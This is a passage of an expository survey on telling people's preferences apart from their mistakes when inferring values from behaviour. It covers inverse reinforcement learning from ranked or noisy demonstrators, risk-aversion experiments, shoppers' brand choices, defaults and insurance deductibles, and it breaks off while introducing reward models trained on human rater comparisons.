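In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) give the observer a ranking of the demonstrators by how well they perform. They wrote the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it in 2019 almost unchanged, with a warning that it was not fit for review in that form. It is still useful for its central observation that an expert who always picks the best of three options shows nothing about how the other two compare. If two weaker demonstrators each pick a different one of those two, and the observer knows which demonstrator does better,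 the observer can rank all three options.

The method describes each demonstrator by how often they visit each place, with later visits counting for less. It searches for a reward function that scores higher-ranked demonstrators above lower-ranked ones by as wide a margin as possible. On a 16×16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, the optimal route did not reveal the difference. When also given three worse kinds of route, the method found a reward function whose best policy performed at least 20% better than one learned from the expert alone.

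Castro and colleagues also applied the method to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranking them by how much of the day they drove without a passenger. They took ten drivers from each of three ranks. The inferred reward was high near bus stations and hospitals, and at the airport, even though the best drivers did not go there often. It was fairly low downtown, where traffic is heavy. These results are plausible, but no true reward exists to compare them with.

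Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the behaviour itself. Each person i acts as if the reward were

Rᵢ = R + εᵢ,

where R is the reward that everyone shares and εᵢ is a personal deviation, which the researchers interpret as a misjudgement of R. Each person also has their own β. The method estimates R, the deviations and the βs together, and demonstrators with a higher β have more influence on R.

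In grid simulations covering 121 combinations of noise and misjudgement, its policies earned 30.3% more on average than those of a standard method that treats all demonstrators alike. The improvement was greatest when demonstrators chose consistently but misjudged the reward. In a simulated lunar landing task with noisy and inaccurate demonstrators, its policy achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, compared with 0.68 times for a standard method. Outside the grids, the researchers measured only performance and did not examine the inferred rewards.

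The conditions of the grid test also favoured the method. The researchers generated the behaviour from the same model they used to interpret it, and drew each person's misjudgements independently around zero, so the misjudgements tended to cancel out. A misjudgement that everyone shared, such as a bias towards the top dish on the menu, would not cancel out.

Their test on two Atari games shows how easily a method can attribute a difference to the wrong cause. They combined play by a trained program with recordings of skilled people, and their method made better use of the mixture than the alternatives did, scoring 17% higher than the standard method. The people had scored higher than the program, with 1,801 points against 1,285 in Space Invaders and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert. But the recordings of people came from web browser screenshots, with different colours and timing, so the "expertise"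 parameters had to account for a difference in recording equipment.

Kim and colleagues also use outside information, in this case a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. In one of their simulations, 20 demonstrators cross a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each knows only one shortcut. They evaluated the truly optimal policy under the reward their method inferred. It fell short of the best possible score by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With a Boltzmann-type method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method fits a reward to typical behaviour, and typical demonstrators miss almost every shortcut.

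They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the optimal answer to an answer with one error 75% of the time. The Boltzmann-type method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. That method gave every demonstrator the same β and no personal deviation, so this does not test what Beliaev and Pedarsani proposed.

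### When the demonstrators want different things

None of these shared-reward experiments includes demonstrators with different values, but the canteen example shows what would happen if they did. Ana picks A 90% of the time and Ben 60%. If the observer ranks Ana above Ben, the method of Castro and colleagues concludes that A is better, because the higher-ranked person eats it more often. If the observer ranks Ben higher, it concludes that B is better, even though both usually choose A. Similarly, a Hangzhou taxi driver who turns down airport trips to stay near home would rank low, and the method would treat that preference as behavior to avoid.

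Beliaev and Pedarsani's model can fit people with different tastes perfectly, but it treats the differences as misjudgements. An economist could use the same equation and call εᵢ, a person's deviation from the shared reward R, that person's taste. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the fit alone does not determine R, since it allows a shared reward of zero with a completely different deviation for each person. They therefore penalise large deviations.

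In the simplest case, where everyone's β is 1 and the penalty is on squared deviations, the shared reward is the average of the individual rewards. Suppose Ana prefers A by 2.197 units and Ben prefers B by 0.847. The "true" gap is then 0.675 in favour of A, so a helper will order A for Ben. Adding a second person with Ben's tastes lowers the gap to 0.168, and adding a third reverses it, so the helper now orders B for Ana. A reward that everyone shared would not depend on who was in the sample. The average might be a reasonable way to settle the disagreement when choosing one dish for the whole group, but it doesn't show what each person really wants.

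The bounds used by Kim and colleagues fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose Ana always eats A, Ben always eats B, and both are getting exactly what they want. The rewards of the two dishes must add up to 1, and the observer assumes that each person falls short of the best reward by at most 0.1. Both bounds hold only if the two rewards differ by 0.1 or less, so the observer concludes that the choice of dish hardly matters. A reward that is the same for every option satisfies any bounds, since nobody can fall short of it. The method therefore always finds a common reward, so it can never show that people don't share one.

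*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimates both preferences and noise for each person instead of assuming that people share either. Its simulated users steer a robot across a floor with preferred roads, busy areas and zones to avoid, and differ in how much they care about each. The paper compares the full method with two shortcuts, one that assigns everyone the same wrong preferences and one that assumes the wrong level of skill.

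The shortcut that assumed the wrong preferences estimated skill poorly. For unskilled users, its estimates did not improve when the number of journeys rose from 20 to 40, although the full method's did. With the shortcut that assumed the wrong level of skill, the loss from acting on the inferred preferences was about 100 times as large as with the full method. Both assumptions were wrong by design, so the comparison shows how much a false assumption worsened the results, not how often such assumptions are false.

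Noise and strength of preference normally appear only as a product, so the full method needs an extra assumption to separate them. In these tests, the researchers made each person's preference weights add up to 1, which fixes the size of the weights and lets the method estimate the noise. This assumes that everyone cares about the task equally in total, so someone who hardly cares how the robot gets across the floor will look unskilled. When the simulated person matched none of the method's candidate combinations of preferences and skill, the average error in skill tripled and the loss was about six times as large.

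Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then tried the method on six real people, who each marked roads and restricted areas on a warehouse plan before steering a simulated robot through it once. Two of them produced very similar journeys, of 130 and 132 steps. Both went against the marked direction of a road 15 times, and neither entered a restricted area. The method rated the first person as fairly skilled and the second as much less so, with a noise level almost three times as high, though the two had marked their plans differently and the second used the roads somewhat less. The estimate for the second person was split between two explanations. Either they were skilled and did not care about using the roads, or they were unskilled and did not care about avoiding the restricted areas. The researchers had no record of what this person was trying to do, so they could not check which was right.

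## Laboratory experiments on preference and error

Experimenters can present the same decision to a person in different forms. If the form shouldn't matter to the person but their answer changes, the change probably comes from their planner. Attitudes to risk are the most studied case. Economists call people *risk averse* if they would accept a sure amount instead of a gamble with a larger average payout. Many economists treat this as a taste, but people can also make the same choices by mistake.

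### Cognitive ability and risk aversion

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues found in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2010) that German adults with lower scores on tests of cognitive ability tend to be more risk averse. According to a 2009 version of the paper, they gave 452 people a *price list*, a table of 20 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a 50% chance of €300. The sure amount rose from €0 in the first row to €190 in the last, so the row where someone switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them.

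The gamble pays €150 on average, but the median person valued it at about €80. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the tests switched 1.25 rows later, and so valued the gamble at about €12 more. This link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income. The researchers suggest that people with lower ability may find it harder to see one gamble as a small part of their lifetime wealth, or may be more influenced by emotion.

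A simpler explanation is that some people make more mistakes. Suppose Ana and Ben both value the gamble at €145, but Ana never makes a mistake and Ben picks the option he likes less in 10% of rows. On the German list, the gamble is better for them in 15 rows and the sure amount in 5. Ana takes the sure amount 5 times, while Ben takes it 5 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.1 = 6 times on average, so he seems to value the gamble at only €135. On a list that runs from €100 to €290, the same error rate would make him seem more willing to take risks than Ana.

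| Sure amounts on the list | Ana's sure choices | Ben's sure choices, on average | Ben seems to value the gamble at |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 to €190 | 5 | 6 | €135 |
| €100 to €290 | 15 | 14 | €155 |

In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) used this effect to reverse the link. They gave Danish adults two price lists, each with ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. On one list, a person who cares only about the average payout takes the safer gamble twice, so slips mostly add safe choices. On the other, that person takes it five times and a moderately risk-averse person takes it more often, so slips remove safe choices for most people.

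In a 2013 version of the paper, Andersson and colleagues report small but statistically significant correlations between cognitive ability and the number of safe choices, −0.073 on the first list and +0.114 on the second. The sign also changed among the 905 people in the analysis who had completed both lists, so the reversal does not come from comparing different people. The two correlations therefore cannot both reflect a stable taste for risk.

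They then combined the two lists and estimated each person's attitude to risk and amount of noise together. Ability predicted noise but had no significant relation to risk aversion. Personality still predicted risk aversion, which was lower among extraverts and higher among agreeable people, so these people seem to have differed in both taste and noise.

Andersson and colleagues suggest that slips also explain the German result, because a person who cared only about the average payout would make few safe choices on that list. This explanation is less convincing because slips in random rows move answers towards the middle of a list, and the median German valuation of €80 was already slightly below the middle. Random slips would therefore have made a typical person look slightly less risk averse.

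The German interviewing procedure could have had a larger effect. Interviewers went through the list from the top, and once someone took the sure amount, the interviewer offered to fill in the remaining rows the same way. In the example, Ben would slip at least once in the first 15 rows about 79% of the time. If his first slip always ended the list, he would seem to value the gamble at about €67 on average, instead of €145. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because few people would take €0 over a chance of €300, but it shows that the direction of the bias depends on the procedure as well as the list.

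The Danish reversal is evidence of error only if people have no reason to value a gamble differently because of the other rows in the table, a normative assumption that few people would dispute. The conclusion also matters for policy, because people with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If they dislike risk, encouraging them to invest could make them worse off, but if they are making mistakes, clearer information could help them.

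### Risk preferences without risk

People often pay more than the average payout for a small chance of winning money, and less than the average payout for a large chance. They also tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing money, and less than the average loss to avoid a large chance. Psychologists call this the *fourfold pattern*. It is a central prediction of *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. The theory also includes *loss aversion*, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

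Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for the same patterns where there was no risk. In one task, people valued a set of 100 boxes, 90 holding $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a *mirror*, they would receive the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50. Anyone who wants more money should value the mirror at exactly $22.50.

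The 184 people in the main experiment undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few, much as they did with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists attribute to risk preferences comes from mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out.

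This design resembles the simulations in which researchers learned a planner from tasks with known rewards. Here the known reward is money, and the normative assumption is that people want more of it. To apply the result to lotteries, one must also assume that people value lotteries and mirrors the same way.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that Oprea's experiment confused participants. Three quarters of them answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. The median person in the remaining quarter valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

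Random answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. Suppose four people correctly value a mirror at $2.50, and a fifth picks a number between $0 and $25 at random, averaging $12.50. The group's expected mean is then $4.50, which looks like overvaluing a small chance. For a mirror worth $22.50, the expected mean is $20.50, which looks like undervaluing a large one. The median is still correct in both cases.

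In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as participants received feedback. Among those who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in every task, and about 75% of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong in this group.

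This reply shows that the deviations have a consistent direction, but random answers would have one too. If someone picks a number at random between $0 and $25 for a mirror worth $2.50, the number will be too high 90% of the time. In tasks with only gains or only losses, random answers would deviate in the predicted direction 75 to 90% of the time. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, because a person who answers carelessly in one half of the experiment will probably do so in the other.

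Direct choices provide a better test, because when people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result towards an even split, not towards the fourfold pattern. Simonsohn reports that George Wu, who worked with him on the comment, ran such an experiment and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* also attributes the errors with mirrors mainly to people who chose at random, and reports that other people's valuations were much closer to the correct amounts.

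Both sides accept that errors can look like attitudes to risk, and Oprea's experiment clearly shows this. His further claim, that such errors explain much of the behaviour in earlier experiments, seems doubtful, because his participants were more confused than those in earlier studies. But even if careful people do treat lotteries differently from mirrors, the difference need not reflect their values, because they may still misjudge probabilities. Oprea points out in his *Reply to Data Colada* that prospect theory is descriptive, and that researchers have long been unsure exactly what it describes.

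### Choosing and stating a value

Experimenters can also test for error by asking about the same gamble in two ways. People can choose between the gamble and a sure amount, or state the sure amount they think is worth as much as the gamble. Since the 1970s, experiments have found that people choose the safer option more often than their stated values imply. Some psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct their preferences as they answer.

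*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, by O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, shows why choices and stated values can disagree even if preferences are stable. Suppose a gamble is worth $30 to Ben, so he always prefers a sure $32. If his choices are noisier than his stated values, he might choose the $32 only 55% of the time but state a value below $32 for the gamble 80% of the time.

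If noise is as likely to push his answers up as down, both percentages must be on the same side of 50%. The same rule applies to a whole population if preferences are also symmetrically distributed and independent of noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the rule on 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. They could reject it in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second. The rest were consistent with stable preferences.

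This is weak support for stability, because the rule permits half of all possible combinations of percentages. In the earlier research, 45% of the observed combinations broke the rule, close to the 50% expected from random percentages. Many of these violations were small enough that they could have been sampling error. The results mainly show that the usual comparison cannot establish that preferences are unstable.

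The two recent studies recorded both the choices and the stated values of each person, which allows a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groupings, each built around one valuation task, with an average of 815 people per grouping. They assumed that preferences and noise are normally distributed and independent of each other, then tested whether the average preference was the same for choices and stated values. They rejected equality in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending on the estimation method.

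Choices implied more risk aversion than stated values in about half of the groupings and less in the other half, so the differences did not all go in the traditional direction. Choices tended to look more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a gamble with two possible outcomes, while stated values tended to look more cautious when the gamble had three. A general tendency to be more cautious when choosing would not produce this pattern.

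These rejections might still be due to the assumptions about noise. Suppose again that the gamble is worth $30 to Ben, but he states $35 four times out of five and $10 the fifth time, so his stated values average $30. He then states a value above $32 80% of the time, but if the noise in his choices is symmetric, he chooses a sure $32 over the gamble more often than not. An observer who assumes symmetric noise in both tasks will wrongly conclude from this that his preference changed.

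O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if noise only has to average zero, a stable preference can produce any combination of percentages strictly between 0 and 100. In their data, the median stated value was $2.77 above the mean, which is a reason for caution about assuming symmetry. The high rejection rate therefore shows that at least one part of the combined model is false, but not which one.

They mention a further possibility, that different tasks bias noise in different ways. They cite 2026 work by Bouchouicha, Oprea and others, who explain differences between separate choices and price lists this way while keeping preferences stable. On that account, each person has one reward and the task changes the planner. A person might also have reasons to want different things when choosing and when naming a price, though this seems less likely when the gamble and the money at stake are the same.

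### Response times

Choices alone can't separate taste from noise, so some researchers also measure how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) showed how response times can reveal which option someone prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise, as long as it averages zero.

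Suppose Ben picks dish A on 60 days out of 100. On those days, A seems better to him by 0.5 units, and on the other 40 days, B seems better by 2 units. On average, B seems better by (40 × 2 − 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.5 units, so he prefers B on average even though he picks A more often. His response times would hint at this, because he would pick B faster than A.

The test counts the choices that Ben makes within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If he has picked A at least as often as B at every time limit, and more often at some, he prefers A. This works because faster choices correspond to larger apparent differences. If A is never behind, Ben is at least as likely to see A ahead by any given amount or more as he is to see B ahead by that much, so the average difference must favor A. In the example, B leads among the fast choices and A leads overall, so the test is inconclusive, which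 is better than the wrong answer we would infer from the 60%.

An observer who treats the result as what Ben wants is making a normative assumption that how good the dishes seem to Ben on average, when he decides, is how good they are for him. This may be reasonable for brief lapses of attention, but it fails for systematic errors. If Ben wrongly believes that dish A makes him ill, he will reject it quickly every day, and the test will confirm that he prefers B.

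Response times are harder to interpret when comparing people. If Ana decides in one second and Ben in three, she may have a stronger preference, or he may read the menu more slowly. The test for one person avoids this problem because it compares only that person's own choices. To use response times to measure how much more Ana likes A than Ben does, an observer would have to assume that they take equally long to choose when their preferences are equally strong, which is a shared-planner assumption.

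### Letting people correct their choices

An experimenter can also show people their inconsistent choices and ask whether they want to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that preferences should not form a cycle. Their answers affected how much money they received. People then chose between gambles, and when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider.

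Many people wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them. This is stronger evidence of error than inconsistency alone, because the people themselves decided that the rule should apply. It also lets an observer classify the same behaviour differently for different people. If Ana and Ben both make a pair of choices like those in the Allais paradox, and Ana revises hers while Ben rejects the rule after thinking about it, the observer has some reason to call her original choices a mistake and his a preference.

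The method makes the normative assumption that people's choices on reflection have more authority than their first choices. This is attractive, but people in a laboratory may revise a choice because the experimenter's question suggests that it was wrong, or because they dislike appearing inconsistent. The method also misses errors that don't produce inconsistency. Ben avoids dish A every time because of a false belief about it, so he has nothing to reconcile until somebody tells him the facts.

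### Regret as evidence of error

Outside the laboratory, people often say they made a mistake without anyone pointing out an inconsistency. Armstrong has proposed using stated regret as a normative assumption. If Ben eats dish B and says he should have had A, the observer takes this as evidence that he prefers A and that choosing B was an error. Without that assumption, an observer could treat Ben's remark as another action he performs for its own sake, or as a failed attempt to lie.

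In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. For example, someone who turns down a sure €100 for a 50% chance of €300 and wins nothing will probably wish they had taken the €100, but the gamble may still have been right for them. If they say they knew at the time that they were choosing badly, that is better evidence of an error.

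Even sincere regret can mislead, since a person who regrets almost everything they do provides little information about any particular choice. People may also hide their disappointment, for example from a relative who has just given them a present. An observer could ask people when their expressions of regret are reliable, but Armstrong points out that their answers are also human statements and may be biased in the same ways. Comparing regret between people also requires assuming that they express it alike. If Ben regrets half of his lunches and Ana none of hers, he may make more mistakes or just complain more.

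Armstrong argues that people's judgements about error depend on a view of what matters to them. He imagines three experiments in which someone offers more money for the same product. In the first, they have just heard a high random number. In the second, the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. In the third, the compliment and the sale will also be broadcast to the world. He would call the first response a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between, even if the offer rose by the same amount in all three.

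## Market data from informed and uninformed buyers

Economists who study ordinary purchases can rarely present one person with the same decision in several forms, as experimenters do, so they look for errors by comparing different people. They find buyers who know a product well, assume that other buyers with similar characteristics would want the same if they knew as much, and count the remaining difference in behaviour as error. This shared-reward assumption is more modest than Stigler and Becker's claim about tastes in general because it covers only one kind of product. For example, it requires a pharmacist and her neighbour to want the same things from an aspirin, but allows them to differ in their other tastes.

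### What experts buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets on its website for $6.29 and its own version for $1.99. Both had the same active ingredient, dosage and directions. People who pay the extra $4.30 may get something they value, or they may overestimate how much better Bayer is. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tried to find out which by looking at what experts buy.

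Suppose Ben buys Bayer and Ana, a pharmacist, buys the store brand. Ben's choice shows that he believes Bayer is worth at least $4.30 more to him. If he is right, he simply has different tastes from Ana. If Bayer is really worth only $0.30 more to either of them, as Ana believes, Ben loses $4.00 on every pack. Ana's purchase shows only that she puts the difference below $4.30. To find the actual figure, an observer would have to see how small the price gap must be before experts switch to Bayer.

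The purchase data came from the market research company Nielsen. Between 2004 and 2011, 125,114 American households scanned the barcodes of what they bought on more than 77 million shopping trips. In surveys, people gave their occupations and tried to pick the active ingredients of five headache remedies from a list. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases of the same kind of pill in the same chain, local market and quarter, and controlled for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership.

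Store brands made up 74% of the headache pills that households bought overall, but 91% of those that pharmacists' households bought. With the controls, a household whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician was 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. Shoppers who knew all five active ingredients were 19 points more likely to choose it than those who knew none, though people who want to save money may also be more likely to read labels. Store brands made up 77% of the salt, sugar and baking soda that chefs bought, compared with 60% for the average household. With the controls, the difference was 12 points.

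The method leaves open whether a brand is worth its higher price. Being a pharmacist or physician reduced the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter across 50 types of health product, while being a chef reduced it by only about 2% across 241 types of food and drink. Because chefs also pay extra for branded food, most people who do so are not making a mistake by this standard.

This greatly affects estimates of what shoppers lose. Americans would spend $44 billion a year less if they bought a store brand whenever a comparable one existed, but the full $44 billion would be a loss only if brands had no value. Bronnenberg and colleagues instead built a model in which a household's true preference between two brands is a fixed multiple, λ, of the preference it acts on. If λ is 1, the household makes no mistake, and if λ is 0, the brands are equally good. They chose λ for each product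 so that the model matched what experts buy. At current prices, the average household would gain $7.92 a year by shopping like a pharmacist or physician for health products and like a chef for food. The gains in their tables total about $0.9 billion a year, a small fraction of the $44 billion, although the larger figure also includes some other products.

Spending on headache remedies would fall by about 14%, but buyers would be better off by only about 4% of what they now spend, because they would give up some features of the national brands that experts also value. The standard error of the 4% is about 2 percentage points, so it is somewhat uncertain whether buyers would gain at all. If prices could adjust, the gain would be about 15%, mainly because the makers of national brands would have to cut their prices from about six times production cost to less than four times. These figures depend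 on strong assumptions about demand and competition, and Bronnenberg and colleagues present them more as illustrations than as forecasts.

### Whether experts want the same things

The experts might buy different products because they have different tastes or circumstances. Income does not explain the difference, because richer households buy fewer store brands. Free samples and staff discounts do not explain it well either, since the difference was still 14 points among main shoppers who were not in paid work. Health workers also chose much the same active ingredients and types of pill as other people, which makes it more plausible that they want the same from a painkiller.

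Another possibility is that people who are careful with money tend to become pharmacists. If so, pharmacists would buy store brands of everything. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each group was to choose the store brand than otherwise similar households.

| Main shopper's occupation | Headache remedies | Salt, sugar and baking soda |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist or physician | 15.3 | 0.2 |
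| Other health worker | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Chef | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Other food preparer | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The top row is good evidence against general thrift among pharmacists and physicians. The chefs are more puzzling, because they differ from other shoppers almost as much on headache remedies as on sugar. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge carries over to other products. If chefs simply liked store brands, we would expect a larger effect across the other food categories.

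To check that occupation matters because of what people know, they looked only at shoppers who named every active ingredient and fully agreed that store brands are "just as safe". Among these shoppers, being a pharmacist or physician raised the chance of buying the store brand by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports their interpretation less than it seems to, because people who dislike store brands for any reason are probably less likely to call them just as safe. Restricting the comparison to those who agree would therefore also reduce differences that come from taste.

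A harder objection is that knowledge may change the benefit a person gets from a product. A familiar brand name may comfort an anxious parent, but a pharmacist doesn't need that comfort. Bronnenberg and colleagues count comfort and familiarity as possible real benefits of a brand, but they assume that experts and other people benefit equally. They argue that any remaining differences in taste would lead them to underestimate people's errors, because physicians probably care more than others about the quality of medicine. That argument is reasonable for quality but does not work for comfort.

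Drugs also have placebo effects, which can depend on the brand. Suppose that Ben's faith in Bayer gives him extra pain relief worth $5 to him. Buying it for an extra $4.30 leaves him $0.70 better off, and a pharmacist who persuaded him that the two products were identical would deprive him of that gain. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes such cases. Their data have a clear advantage over laboratory answers, since people were spending their own money on things they meant to use. But more purchases of the same kind could not test the benchmark, because Ben would buy Bayer whether he was mistaken about its benefits or really got them.

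### Using people who ignore the default

For many decisions, there is no obvious group of experts. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use people's choices to find a reference group instead. They consider decisions with a *frame*, a feature that affects what some people choose but not which option is better for them. A common example is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. They assume that people who would choose the same option under either default prefer that option. The others choose whichever option is the default, so their choices do not reveal what they want.

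In one example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. Suppose the two groups of customers are otherwise alike, and nobody rejects an option merely because it is the default. Then 40% of customers would give permission under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would follow the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, want to give permission.

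This figure applies to all customers only if following the default is unrelated to what people want, a condition that Goldin and Reck call *consistency independence*. The condition holds in one column of the table and fails in the other.

| Percentage of all customers | Condition holds | Condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always give permission | 40 | 40 |
| Always refuse | 35 | 35 |
| Follow the default but want to give permission | 13.3 | 5 |
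| Follow the default but want to refuse | 11.7 | 20 |
| Total who want to give permission | 53.3 | 45 |

Customers behave identically in the two columns, but in one most want to give permission and in the other most want to refuse. The condition could fail in this way if people who find privacy settings confusing are also unusually keen on privacy. Without any assumption about the customers who follow the default, the total could be from 40% to 65%.

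An observer can test the condition by making people less sensitive to the default without changing what they want, for example by simplifying the privacy settings. In a numerical illustration by Goldin and Reck, 45% of customers always give permission after the change, 50% always refuse, and 5% still follow the default. Those who stopped following the default make up 20% of all customers, with 5% giving permission and 15% refusing. So only a quarter of this group wants to give permission, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. At most 50% of all customers want to give permission, even counting everyone who still follows the default. The test is valid only if simpler settings do not change anyone's preferences, but this seems easier to accept than the condition being tested.

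Goldin and Reck applied their method to the choice of whether to join an employer's pension plan, which has much more at stake than buying aspirin. In April 1998, a large American company began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. Before the change, 49.1% joined, and afterwards 85.9% did. Under the assumptions described earlier, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of these wanted to join.

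Consistency independence probably fails here. When Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, they found that in groups with more consistent employees, a larger share of those consistent employees tended to want to join. They therefore compared several assumptions about the employees who follow the default.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to join | Share of all employees |
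|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, they are the employees with least at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The estimates for all employees differ fairly little because most employees are consistent. The estimates differ much more for employees who follow the default, the only people whose enrolment depends on which default the company chooses.

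People can make the same mistake consistently. In several groups of young, low-paid employees, most of those who chose consistently did not want to join. The reason could be impatience, which the method would then count as a preference. But employees had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions, and the groups least likely to stay that long were also the least likely to want to join. This suggests that many of those who declined had a good reason, though impatient people may also change jobs more often.

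### Options that buyers did not consider

Some buyers understand a product well but do not consider every version of it. An observer who assumes they do may infer that they have extreme tastes. In car insurance, the *deductible* is the part of a claim that the household pays itself. At one American insurer, lowering the deductible from $500 to $250 cost an average of $65 a year. The average chance of a claim was 8.8%, so the extra $250 of cover was worth only about $22 a year on average. A household that considered both deductibles and chose $250 seems very averse to risk, but the choice is not evidence of such strong aversion if the household considered only deductibles of $250 or less.

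In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 111,890 households that chose among this insurer's five deductibles: $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. Studies of such choices usually assume that every household considered all the options. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household considered at least three. Unlike many models of attention, theirs lets the options a household considers depend in any way on its attitude to risk.

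They expressed risk aversion in money, as the amount above the average loss of $100 that a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The last row comes from an earlier study of Israeli car insurance by Cohen and Einav.

| Assumption about the options households considered | Payment above the average loss |
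|---|---|
| At least three, with no other restriction | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of a given size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with some deductibles more likely to be considered than others | $211 to $216 |
| All options (Cohen and Einav, 2007) | $267 |

Risk aversion could therefore be much lower than the standard estimate, but the data do not show that it is, because the top row's range also includes $267. The data are even consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk. The two narrow ranges result from assuming that the options a household considers are independent of its risk aversion and follow a particular random process.

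There is good evidence that many households did not choose the best of the five options. About 15% chose the $200 deductible, although it was almost never the best one. The insurer charged the same amount to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100. If a household thinks saving $50 on a claim is worth that amount, it should pay the same again to save another $100 and choose the $100 deductible; otherwise, it should keep the $250 deductible. This reasoning holds exactly for households that care only about average cost, and Barseghyan and colleagues found that it also holds for practically every household at any plausible level of risk aversion.

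Yet slightly more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. Random noise cannot explain this in the usual models, because a household should be more likely to choose the better of those two options than to choose $200. A household that never considered the better option could still choose $200. Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five options. This figure assumes that the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, and that households always choose the best option they consider.

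Allowing for noise makes it harder to measure risk aversion. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random variation equal to 10% of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion hardly changed. At 50%, the data were consistent with nobody being averse to risk.

Even an observer who knew which deductibles a household considered would need to know why it left out the others. A sales agent may not have mentioned the $1,000 deductible, which would be a difference in environment. The household may have overlooked that option, which would be a difference in planner. Or the household may have ruled it out because it could not come up with $1,000 after an accident. An adviser who recommended the $1,000 deductible would probably help a household that had overlooked it, but could leave a household without savings unable to repair its car.

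## Disagreement among people who rate language model answers

People who rate language model answers help decide what everyone else who uses those models will read, whereas the mistakes of shoppers and insurance customers usually hurt themselves. If a developer misunderstands why raters disagree, the error therefore affects all of the model's users. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three influential training projects treated all feedback as coming from one person, although the people involved disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

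### How comparisons train a reward model

A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a *reward model*, usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it gives each answer a single score, r(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the probability that a rater picks y₁:

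P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

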